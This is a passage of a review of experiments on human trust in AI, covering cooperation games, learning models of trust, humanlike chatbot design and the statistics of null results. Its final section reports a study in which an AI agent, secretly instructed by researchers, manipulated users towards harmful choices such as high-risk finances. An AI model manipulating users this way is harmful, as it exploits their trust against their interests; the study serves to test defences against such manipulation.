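In these two games, the AI's points benefited nobody in either country. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain in which an artificial agent played on behalf of a human. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. When the game lasted a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent and more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate. Having a human beneficiary may have protected the agent in the one-shot games, but it did not prevent exploitation in the repeated ones.

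Longer play can also reduce the gains from exploitation if the machine retaliates. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 points and the cooperator got none.

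Without any conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them made choices that best fitted a strategy of always defecting. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and then mostly played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points over an average game of five rounds, and one who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for always defecting. People who did so must have misjudged the model, either because they expected it to defect or because they did not expect it to retaliate.

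When people could chat with GPT-5.2 once before each game, cooperation rose to 84%, and constant defection practically disappeared. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than others did with a human partner. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people are not reluctant to cooperate with an AI once they can talk to it. However, the games with chat and GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster and all the others in Birmingham, so differences between the two groups of students may explain part of both results. The experiment also included no games between humans without chat, so it cannot show whether people cooperate less with an AI than with a human when nobody can talk.

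### ChatGPT deciding for another player

In the British experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant. When people knew that it was deciding, they trusted it less and also cooperated less, both in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (49%, against 56% with a human) and in a Stag Hunt (70% against 76%). Since players gain nothing by exploiting a partner who cooperates in the Stag Hunt, the drop there suggests some real distrust. Unlike in the trust game, this distrust was misplaced, because ChatGPT always cooperated in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

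Distrust does not fully explain the lower cooperation with AI, however. As trustees, participants returned an average of 2.35 of the 6 available units when ChatGPT had decided to trust them and 2.55 when a human had, even though a trustee has nothing to fear at that point. Participants also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person.

The researchers combined all five games into an index of how much participants' choices benefited the two players. When chance determined whether the other participant or ChatGPT decided, the index was 0.69 for choices directed at the human and 0.65 for choices directed at ChatGPT. When the other participant could openly choose to delegate, the gap doubled, with 0.71 towards people who decided for themselves and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. Part of the gap may therefore be a reaction to the person's choice to delegate rather than to ChatGPT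 itself.

When delegation was hidden, the index was 0.71, about the same as with a known human. People delegated 41% of their decisions in these conditions, so if participants had given ChatGPT's possible involvement that much weight, the index should have fallen to about 0.67. Perhaps people react to AI only when its involvement is obvious. Making choices side by side may also matter, because participants made only one choice when delegation was hidden.

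ChatGPT can also write a player's messages without making their decisions. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) ran a trust game with 1,082 people in which some trustees could either write a message or pick a promise written by ChatGPT. Trustors knew that such promises were available. Trustees made more promises when they had this option, but trustors believed the AI-written ones less. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall trust was about the same as when people could write only their own messages. Here the mere possibility that AI was involved does seem to have made people more sceptical, perhaps because a promise, unlike a choice between two options, depends on sincerity.

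### Expecting a machine to be rational

In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, often two-thirds. Each player therefore wants to pick a somewhat lower number than the others, and if everyone follows this reasoning to its end, everyone picks zero.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students picked numbers in a game against two other students and then against the language models ChatGPT and Claude. They picked 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share who picked zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who picked zero against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by picking zero so that everyone could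 share the prize.

Practice may explain part of the difference, since every student played against people before facing the models. When the one session in which the relevant game against people came first is excluded, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 to 4 points and is no longer significant. The only evidence that people expect cooperation from language models in this game is four students' explanations.

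The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50. But any student who picked a number below 50 still won. If a student picked 0, for example, the average was 33.3 and the target was two-thirds of that, or about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A player can therefore overestimate a machine and still earn as much as one who judged it correctly.

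### What these games can say about trust

Believing that a machine is rational is different from trusting it. In the beauty contest, this belief leads a player to pick a low number. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it would lead the player to expect the machine to defect if they also thought it cared only about its own points. Neither response requires the player to think the machine is honest or well-meaning.

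Cooperation rates can also mislead about which group trusts AI more. In the study by Karpus and colleagues, Americans cooperated with AI less often than the Japanese did, yet 63% of the Americans and 57% of the Japanese expected the AI to cooperate over both games, a difference that was not significant. Stated expectations, trustors' choices and behaviour in the Stag Hunt are better evidence of trust than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

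Describing the AI as similar to humans may have influenced even the stated expectations. The games that Karpus and colleagues used are also meant to represent encounters with a machine that serves somebody else, such as when a cyclist meets another person's automated car. People who use an AI agent for their own purposes usually have no reason to exploit it.

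## Repeated trust games and models of learned trust

In a trust game with many rounds, players can adjust their trust as they see how a partner behaves. Researchers describe these changes with learning models, which separate how much someone trusts an AI from how easily new evidence changes that trust.

### Trust as a tally of past observations

The simplest of these models, the Beta-Binomial, represents a belief about an AI's reliability as a count of successes and failures, including imaginary ones that stand for prior expectations. Suppose Anna expects her agent to get 70% of bookings right, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get seven right and three wrong. If the next booking is wrong, her estimate falls to 7 out of 11, or 63.6%. After three wrong bookings in a row, it is 7 out of 13, or 53.8%.

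Someone who starts with an expectation p₀, held as firmly as n₀ observations, and then sees c successes and f failures should expect a success rate of

$$p = \frac{n_0\,p_0 + c}{n_0 + c + f}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence, applied to a system with a constant success rate. The level p₀ and the firmness n₀ can vary separately. A person who has watched an agent make a thousand bookings and a person who has heard one rumour about it may both expect it to succeed 70% of the time, and a survey that records only this percentage would show them as equally trusting.

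*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this firmness "stickiness" and measures it by asking people what they would believe about an AI after one right answer, and what they would believe after one wrong answer. In the model, the two replies differ by 1/(n₀ + 1). Anna would reply 72.7% and 63.6%, a difference of one eleventh, so her n₀ is 10. Many people don't update their beliefs this neatly, and the method gave a usable estimate for only 440 of 720 sets of replies, according to a reanalysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

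People also tend to update less than they would under the model. Biswas and colleagues measured updates that were, on average, roughly half the size of the model's. Someone who updated half as much as Anna would be at 66.8% after one failure and 61.9% after three.

### Why firm trust is also slow to correct

Suppose a competitor posts three fake complaints about the agent, and Anna counts each one as a failure. The firmer her belief, the less they lower her estimate of the agent's success rate. Suppose instead that an update really lowers that rate to 40%, and 12 of her next 30 bookings are right. The table shows what she would then believe, starting from 70% in every case.

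| Firmness of the first belief | After three fake complaints | After 30 bookings at the new 40% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 observations | 28.0% | 41.9% |
| 10 observations | 53.8% | 47.5% |
| 100 observations | 68.0% | 63.1% |

With a firmness of 100, Anna almost ignores the fake complaints, but after a month of bad bookings she still thinks the agent is right most of the time. If her first belief counts as much as n₀ bookings, then after n new bookings the gap between her belief and the new success rate shrinks, on average, to n₀/(n₀ + n) of its original size. Halving the gap therefore takes n₀ new bookings.

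An experiment in which a misleading warning hardly changes people's trust is therefore only partly good news, because the same people would probably also respond slowly to an accurate warning unless they could tell the two apart. The formula does not distinguish between them, because it counts every observation equally and assumes that the system never changes. For AI products, which developers update often, old observations should count for less.

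### Learning from surprise

Reinforcement-learning models give old observations less weight automatically. Most of the work on trust uses a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning: the new value equals the old value plus a learning rate times the surprise. In symbols,

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(r_t - V_t)$$

where V is what the person expects, r is what happens (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The surprise is the difference between r and V. The equation that Lee and See describe for operators' trust has the same form, but in continuous time.

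With a learning rate of 1/11, the Rescorla-Wagner rule also lowers Anna's belief from 70% to 63.6% after one failure. After three failures it is 52.6%, slightly below the tally's 53.8%, and the two models then move further apart. In the tally, each new observation is a smaller share of the total, so the learning rate shrinks as experience grows. If Anna's tally has reached 70 successes out of 100, one more failure lowers her belief by only 0.7 percentage points. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a failure at 70% lowers it by 6.4 points even after years of use. Trust that follows this rule never becomes firm, but it adapts faster when the AI changes. The tally also ignores the order of events, so ten successes followed by ten failures produce the same belief as the reverse, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the latest outcomes the most weight.

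Researchers often fit one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. This does more than slow the learning down. If a partner returns money with probability p, a person's expectation settles around the value at which the average upward and downward steps cancel out:

$$V^{*} = \frac{p\,\alpha_{+}}{p\,\alpha_{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}}$$

If the two learning rates are equal, V* equals p and the person's expectation is right on average. But someone with a learning rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones will expect a partner who returns money half the time to do so about 67% of the time, however long they play.

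To predict choices, the models also need a rule that turns expectations into actions. Under the usual rule, the player is more likely to pick the option with the higher value, and a parameter called temperature sets how random the choice is. At a very high temperature, the player chooses almost at random.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes learning about AI fairly well, at least in simple tasks. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only the confidence the AI reported. The paper's model applies the rule to both baseline trust and the weight people give to reported confidence, and it matched 75% of the judgements. At the start, participants behaved as if an AI that reported 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. With an overconfident AI, they correctly judged 55% of the first ten answers and 87% of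 the last ten. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people still judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly over the last 20 trials. They relied less on their initial assumption that high confidence meant a right answer, but they had not learned to treat it as a sign of a wrong one.

### Partners labelled human or AI

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) used this kind of model to compare how people learn about human and AI partners. In the experiment, 148 people played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six trustees, some labelled human and some labelled AI. Participants did not know that a program controlled every trustee, returning money with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Because the human and AI trustees followed the same probabilities, any difference in how participants responded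 to them came from the label and picture.

At the start, people invested about equally in both kinds of partner. As play went on, they invested more often in the AI because they were less likely to stop investing in it after a loss. After a successful investment, they behaved the same towards both. The fitted learning rate for bad outcomes was also lower with AI, and the temperature was higher. The initial expectation and the learning rate for good outcomes did not differ between the labels.

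Tan and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is more resilient than trust in people, which fits Schniter and colleagues' suggestion that people might forgive an unreliable robot more easily than an unreliable person. But the same result also shows that trust in AI was poorly calibrated. With human partners, investment fell faster the less often the partner returned money, while with AI partners the return probability made no significant difference to how investment changed over time. In a game that triples the stake, a partner who returns money a quarter of the time loses the investor money on average, even if each return is the full tripled amount, so continuing to invest in such an AI was a mistake. More rounds would not necessarily correct it, because by the formula for V*, a lower learning rate for losses leaves expectations permanently too high.

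Some of the extra investment may reflect more random choices rather than greater trust. If someone would invest in a bad partner 12% of the time, doubling the temperature, which sets how random choices are, would raise that to 27% without changing the person's opinion of the partner. With a good partner, however, the same change would lower investment from 88% to 73%. Tan and colleagues estimate that investment in AI would level off higher whatever the return probability, so randomness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

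Hang, Ling and Liu ran a longer game, in which 100 people played 50 rounds. Partners were either high or low in trustworthiness, and the instructions presented them as humans or as AI. People came to invest more in trustworthy partners and less in untrustworthy ones, and they reacted about as strongly to unexpected gains as to violations of trust. This could be consistent with the findings of Tan and colleagues, who compared reactions to an AI's failures with reactions to a human's, because someone can react equally to good and bad surprises on average and still be more lenient towards AI.

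*Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, a preprint about the 50-round game, adds that people adapted even when they met a new partner in every round. Since no partner had a track record, people must have been learning about partners in general. Someone who has had bad experiences with one AI agent may likewise start out trusting the next one less.

Labels can also change how people play when both players are human. In *Who is AI?*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) paired 84 investors with 84 trustees for 40 rounds. Each player could be labelled "human" or "AI", and investors had ¥20 per round. Investors labelled AI sent less, especially to trustees labelled human. Trustees labelled AI returned more, perhaps because they thought an AI should be of service. Investors sent more after a generous return, regardless of the labels, and their learning rates did not differ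 between labels.

The label therefore influenced what people did more than how fast they learned. Liu and colleagues also report that AI-labelled investors chose more randomly when facing human-labelled trustees, but their evidence is a higher "inverse temperature", which usually means less randomness. Because the label also made trustees more generous, it changed the behaviour that investors were learning from. The design is therefore better suited to studying how people behave when others take them for a machine than how they learn to trust a real one.

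### A chatbot as friend or servant

A chatbot's manner can work like a label too. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which 132 students took advice from a chatbot called Tobi on investing in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership for works of art. Tobi talked like a friend to about half the students and like a servant to the rest, calling them "master" and using formal language. In each of seven rounds, students had 100 virtual coins and decided how many to entrust to Tobi. They all lost money in rounds 4 and 6 and made money in the others.

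Students entrusted an average of 76.0 coins to the friend version of the chatbot Tobi in the first round and 65.7 to the servant version. In the second round, after a gain, the averages rose to 82.4 and 69.2, which widened the gap. But the two groups' ratings of their trust in Tobi, on a scale from 0 to 10, did not differ significantly in either round, and at the end both groups judged Tobi about equally honest, helpful and capable. The friendly manner seems to have made students more willing to take a risk without improving their opinion of the chatbot.

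The losses affected ratings much more than investments. Across both groups, the average rating fell from 8.2 to 6.2 after the first loss, recovered to 7.3 after the next gain, fell to 5.5 after the second loss and ended at 7.1. Investment fell from 76 to 71 coins after the first loss. After the second loss, it rose from 74 to 79, probably because students invested all their coins in the last round. The five best players also had a chance of a bonus and a post as campus ambassador for the fictitious company, and such prizes encourage gambling.

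The results only partly support the article's conclusion that friendship with a chatbot softens the damage from failures and helps trust recover. After the first loss, ratings fell by 1.5 points for the friend and 2.6 for the servant, a significant difference. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much investment dropped, or in how much ratings or investment recovered. Since every student saw the same gains and losses, the experiment cannot show whether a friendly manner would preserve trust in a chatbot that fails more often. The chatbot's messages also came from research assistants following a script, so students were chatting with a person.

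### Does the label or the record matter more?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), which let people choose between human and AI partners in three studies with 975 participants in total. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points met two candidates and could keep the points or invest them all in one candidate, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Selectors met new pairs each round, so they could learn about bots and humans as groups but not build a relationship with anyone.

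In the first study, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points, compared with 11.4 for humans in the same groups. But the candidates' identities were hidden, and selectors chose bots 41% of the time and humans 45%. Selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans. They could have done better by picking whoever wrote the longer message, which would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that had one.

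Jiang and colleagues explain this with an extended Rescorla-Wagner model in which a surprise from one kind of partner also changes expectations of the other. When selectors did not know which partners were human and which were bots, a stingy human lowered their expectations of bots, and a generous bot raised their expectations of humans.

In the second study, some groups saw icons that marked candidates as human or bot. At first, the labels made selectors less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds, they chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53%. Distrust does not explain this, because selectors already expected bots to return at least as much as humans (13.7 points against 12.1). In some of the cooperation games, too, people treated machines differently for reasons other than expected returns. But in the second half of the ten rounds, selectors chose bots 54% of the time and humans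 39%. The third study found the same reversal over 18 rounds. Its selectors eventually favoured bots even when identities were hidden, but they also became more likely to keep their points and invest in nobody.

A good record can therefore overcome a dislike of the label within about ten rounds, if people can see the record and know whom it belongs to. The label helped selectors here because they could use it to group their experiences, so a label's effect need not fade as people gain experience. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the effect was absent at first and appeared during play, because people gave an AI's failures less weight. The record mattered more than the label in most of these games, but the label affected what people learned from the record.

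Jiang and colleagues also made learning unusually easy. After each round, selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they had not chosen, so someone who avoided bots could still discover that bots were generous. Like Lee and See's operators who had gone back to manual control, people who avoid an AI in everyday life rarely get this information, so an initial bias could last much longer.

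### What minutes of play can say about lasting trust

The participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment typically finished in about nine minutes, which shows how fast people can learn when feedback is immediate and unambiguous. But the learning rate in these models is per round, so they make the same prediction whether rounds are ten seconds or ten days apart. Over a week, a person might forget a loss or hear about a scandal. Tan and colleagues extrapolate from 20 rounds, played with a partner whose return probability never changed, to estimate where investment would level off if the game went on forever.

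Short series of trials also make it hard to tell which model is right. Biswas and colleagues had ten trials per person and task. They tested their method on data simulated from seven of their models, so they knew which model was correct. The method identified the correct model 60% of the time at best, and between 4% and 16% of the time for four of the seven. An estimate of one person's learning rate from so few trials is very unreliable, though averages over many people are better.

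In the reanalysis, 67.3% of people's reported beliefs did not change after they learned whether the AI had been right. Among the reports that did change, Biswas and colleagues found that people moved about 95% as far as they should under the Beta-Binomial model. The average of one half may therefore come from people who usually leave their answer alone and occasionally revise it almost fully. Trust of that kind would look stable for a while and then drop suddenly. But the 95% figure probably overestimates how much people learn, because it excludes every case in which they did not change their answer. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it.

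People behave differently when they know a relationship is about to end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites research on games between people in which experienced players trusted much less if the number of rounds was fixed than if play could always continue. Investing early can encourage a partner who may respond to treat the investor well later, but in the last round there is no later. The students in Shanghai did the reverse and invested most at the end, when they had nothing left to save their coins for. Investments near the end of a game are therefore a poor guide to what people would do with an AI agent they expect to use for years.

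## Experiments that try to change trust in a single sitting

In games with many rounds, people changed their trust because they saw what a partner did with their money. Other experimenters vary an AI's name, its tone or what people hear about its motives, and compare trust across groups that met different versions. If trust is the same in every group, it is durable in the sense that it resisted a brief attempt to change it. Many of these experiments address the common worry that a humanlike manner leads people to trust chatbots more than they should.

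### A more humanlike chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of what makes a chatbot seem human. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, and almost 68% then rated it somewhat or completely humanlike. When people explained their impressions in their own words, they most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

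The researchers used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot for their main experiment, which had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two things independently:

- **Design.** The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, a casual style and replies of uneven length and speed. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies.
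- **Sociability.** The sociable chatbot was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

About 600 people chatted with each version in their own language for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew they were talking to an AI.

On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither. The design alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so the two effects simply add up. People also wrote more to the most humanlike version, with an effect size of d = 0.25. (The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread between individuals. The paper's text gives this figure for the number of messages, but its graph shows message length.)

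Participants then played a one-shot trust game in which they could send the chatbot any part of 100 points worth real money. They sent practically identical amounts to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). Self-reported trust and ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence also did not rise significantly in the whole sample.

Before people chose an amount, the researchers told all of them that nobody knew how the AI would decide and that it was motivated to maximise its own points.

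### How to show that an effect is absent

Small experiments miss most small effects, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that there was no effect. To show that an effect is absent, researchers have to choose the smallest effect they would care about and rule out effects that large or larger. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose d = 0.20, which psychologists conventionally call small.

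Their equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data are compatible with a true effect of +0.20 or more, and the other whether they are compatible with −0.20 or less. If the data contradict both, the true effect probably lies somewhere in between. With about 598 people in each group, the standard error of d, which is the typical amount by which chance shifts it, is

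$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{598}} \approx 0.058$$

The observed effect of 0.002 is therefore about 3.4 standard errors below +0.20 and 3.5 above −0.20, which is enough to rule out both. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.10. In the robot experiment by Schniter and colleagues, the standard deviation of the amounts was around 30% of what each trustor had. If the amounts varied as much between people here, an effect of 0.20 would be 6 points out of 100, and the interval would extend about 3 points either way.

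The researchers also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across the pairs of versions, the data were between 11.9 and 34.6 times more probable if the design had no effect than if it had some effect. At 34.6, someone who initially thought both hypotheses equally likely should end up 97% sure there was no effect.

These numbers sound more conclusive than they are, because they depend on what "some effect" means. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite a shortcut published by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. For two groups with N people in total, it comes to roughly

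$$BF_{01} \approx \sqrt{N}\; e^{-t^{2}/2}$$

where t is the observed difference in standard errors. With 1,196 people and a t of 0.038, the formula gives 34.6, the top of the reported range. In effect, it assumes that if the design matters at all, it probably matters enormously: more than half of the effects it allows for are larger than a full standard deviation. Nobody expects emojis and small talk to do that much, so "no effect" wins easily. If the alternative is instead that effects are typically around 0.20, the same data give a Bayes factor of only about 3.6, and the undecided person should end up 78% sure. The equivalence test is better evidence here because it states which effects it rules out.

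### Brazil, Japan and the average of six countries

The equivalence test applies to the average of the six countries, not each country, so a moderate rise in one could cancel out a moderate fall in another. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.40 or more within a country.

There are some signs of this in people's answers. In Brazil, humanlike versions raised self-reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again, and the tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with the humanlike design but without the sociable manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any country. They made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the baseline on six outcomes in six countries. Even if the design had no effect anywhere,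 about five of these would reach the usual 5% level by chance. The fact that several outcomes rose together in Brazil adds only a little evidence, because the same people reported all of them, and an unusually enthusiastic group would give higher answers to every question.

The researchers suggest that people in Japan know humanlike machines well and may therefore be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But even the most humanlike version did not significantly raise Japanese ratings of human-likeness, so it isn't clear that people there were reacting to human-likeness. The abstract's claim that design choices fostering trust in one country may reduce it in another is based largely on these results.

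### Telling people what the AI wants

A few words about motives had a much larger effect in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), an experiment with 400 Americans. Before playing a trust game with 10 tokens, each participant read a short description of the other player. It introduced the player as a human or an AI agent, rated their skill at the game as 1/10 or 10/10, and called them either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" (high warmth) or an "opponent" who wants what's best for themselves (low warmth). The table shows the average number of tokens people sent.

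| Description of the other player | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for the participant | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what's best for themselves | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Participants sent an AI agent 2.85 more tokens when it had good intentions, and a human 1.46 more. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected skill to matter more than good intentions for AI, but high skill raised the average amount sent only from 4.89 to 5.56 tokens, with a similar increase for humans and AI.

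"Warmth" in this experiment is mainly information about what the other player will do with the money. A partner who wants the best for the participant has a reason to send tokens back, so it makes sense for the participant to send more. The chatbot in the six-country experiment could be warm in manner, but the researchers had told everyone that it wanted to maximise its own points, which is nearly the same as the low-warmth description. Participants who believed this had little reason to send more money just because the chatbot had asked a friendly question about dinner.

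It is harder to explain why people trusted a self-interested AI less than a self-interested human. Samson and Zaleskiewicz connect this to the fear that AI with its own goals could turn against people. A more modest explanation is that people expect even a selfish human to feel some obligation after receiving a gift, but expect a selfish program to keep everything. The researchers asked participants how friendly, trustworthy and competent the other player seemed, but do not report asking how many tokens participants expected back, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The difference in how much warmth mattered for AI and for humans was also only just significant (p = 0.04). Each token was worth a penny, so nobody could lose more than 10 pence.

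### Humanlike advisers

Some experiments find that a small humanlike feature makes an AI adviser more influential. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) reports a series of experiments by the marketing researchers Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky. Participants, all in romantic relationships, imagined choosing between a risky and a safe investment fund and then received advice to switch to the other one. They were more willing to follow this advice from their partner than from an automated adviser. But in an experiment with 298 people, participants were as willing to follow an automated adviser called "Alex" as their partner, and more willing than when the same adviser had no name. The statistical analysis linked the name's effect mainly to affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cares about one's well-being.

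Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also called their humanlike chatbot Alex, but the name, along with much else, made no difference to how much money people sent. This may be because people learned more about the chatbot from four minutes of conversation, whereas the name was one of the few things they knew about the imagined adviser in Hermann and Alberhasky's study. Hermann and Alberhasky also asked people how likely they were to follow advice about hypothetical money.

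An experiment's design can also exaggerate the effect of human-likeness. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chatbots with three levels of humanlike appearance, each with and without empathic replies. Both features raised reported trust by amounts very rarely seen in psychology. But each person rated every version, so the differences were easy to notice, and participants could probably guess which chatbot the researchers expected them to prefer. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people trusted automation more after using a chatbot whose personality they had configured themselves. The study compared the same people before and after they used the chatbot, and any capable chatbot might have had a similar effect.

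Other experiments found little or no effect:

- Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products. Humanlike wording did not make people more likely to trust the products overall, though it may have mattered for particular kinds of product.
- Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose imaginary patients and then hear an AI's opinion in a human-sounding or a flat, mechanical voice. When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, and the voice made no significant difference.
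- In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, an experiment with counselling chatbots, a humanlike appearance had no significant overall effect on trust. But participants rated the machine-like counsellor as the more humanlike of the two, so the change in appearance did not work as intended.

Most of these results are much weaker evidence of no effect than the equivalence test in six countries. For instance, in the experiment with voices, the AI disagreed with participants only 162 times in each voice, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results for humanlike features in studies that averaged 197 participants. A two-group experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

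People may also rate an AI as far more trustworthy than a human adviser without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92). Yet they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant.

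With about 140 people per group, however, the data are compatible with anything from a £10 decrease in donations to a £1 increase when ChatGPT gave advice, compared with no advice, and the Bayes factor favours no effect by only 2.4 to 1. The advisers also gave people little reason to change their minds. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT and the human advisers both averaged about £36, and 87% of the ChatGPT advisers affirmed what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human ones. Donations are therefore a poor measure of trust in this experiment, because someone can trust an adviser completely and still not change a decision the adviser agrees with.

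### Do cues work only through beliefs about competence and intent?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that human-likeness raises trust only when people also think the AI is competent and shares their goals. In their experiment, the humanlike versions changed neither belief. This explanation is almost true by definition for self-reported trust, because competence and shared goals resemble the qualities that Mayer and colleagues say make someone trustworthy, which are ability, benevolence and integrity. An experiment could still show that the explanation is false for trust measured by what people do with their money.

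Several results fit the idea that people trust an agent more when it seems capable and well-intentioned. Participants sent more to an AI agent when they read that it wanted the best for them. In the experiments by Oudah and colleagues, people sent more money to a robot described as able to plan and control itself. The result for the adviser named Alex also fits, if the name made people feel that the adviser cared about them. The review also describes a study in which presenting an adviser as human changed how far people accepted its advice, but only when the analysis controlled for perceived competence. Perceived competence therefore can't fully explain that effect, though perceived good intentions might explain the rest.

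The clearest counterexample comes from an experiment with the investment chatbot Tobi. At the start, students entrusted more coins to its friendly version than to its servant-like one, although they did not rate the friendly version more honest, helpful or capable. But they gave these ratings only after seven rounds of gains and losses, which may have erased an earlier difference.

None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by combining a humanlike manner with different statements about motives. If the explanation is right, Alex should receive more money than a plain chatbot when people have to guess the AI's motives, but not when they already know them.

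If people do respond to a chatbot's stated motives and ignore its emojis, that is a good sign for calibration, because a credible statement of motives is evidence about whether the chatbot will return money and a casual tone is not. False statements are the worry. A company can write "I only want what's best for you" into a chatbot's greeting as easily as it can add an emoji, and in the experiment by Samson and Zaleskiewicz, one such sentence from the researchers nearly doubled the amount people sent to an AI agent.

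### Learning that an agent was manipulative

People may also learn about an AI's intentions by finding out that it has been working against them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on a subject such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to push people towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. For 238 participants, the chat window showed a warning after the agent's third reply and marked its manipulative messages from then on. These participants could open a marked message to see the tactic and the hidden motive behind it. The other 250 talked to the same agent without warnings.

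Without warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with warnings. The table shows how they rated the agent afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the agent | Without warnings | With warnings | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
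| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |

People who saw no warnings were fairly confident that the agent meant well, so a few minutes with a manipulative AI did not make them suspicious. The warnings reduced moral trust more than confidence in the agent's ability. This is some evidence against the philosophical objection that people merely rely on machines rather than trust them, although the experiment had no comparison group that learned of an equally harmful but honest mistake.

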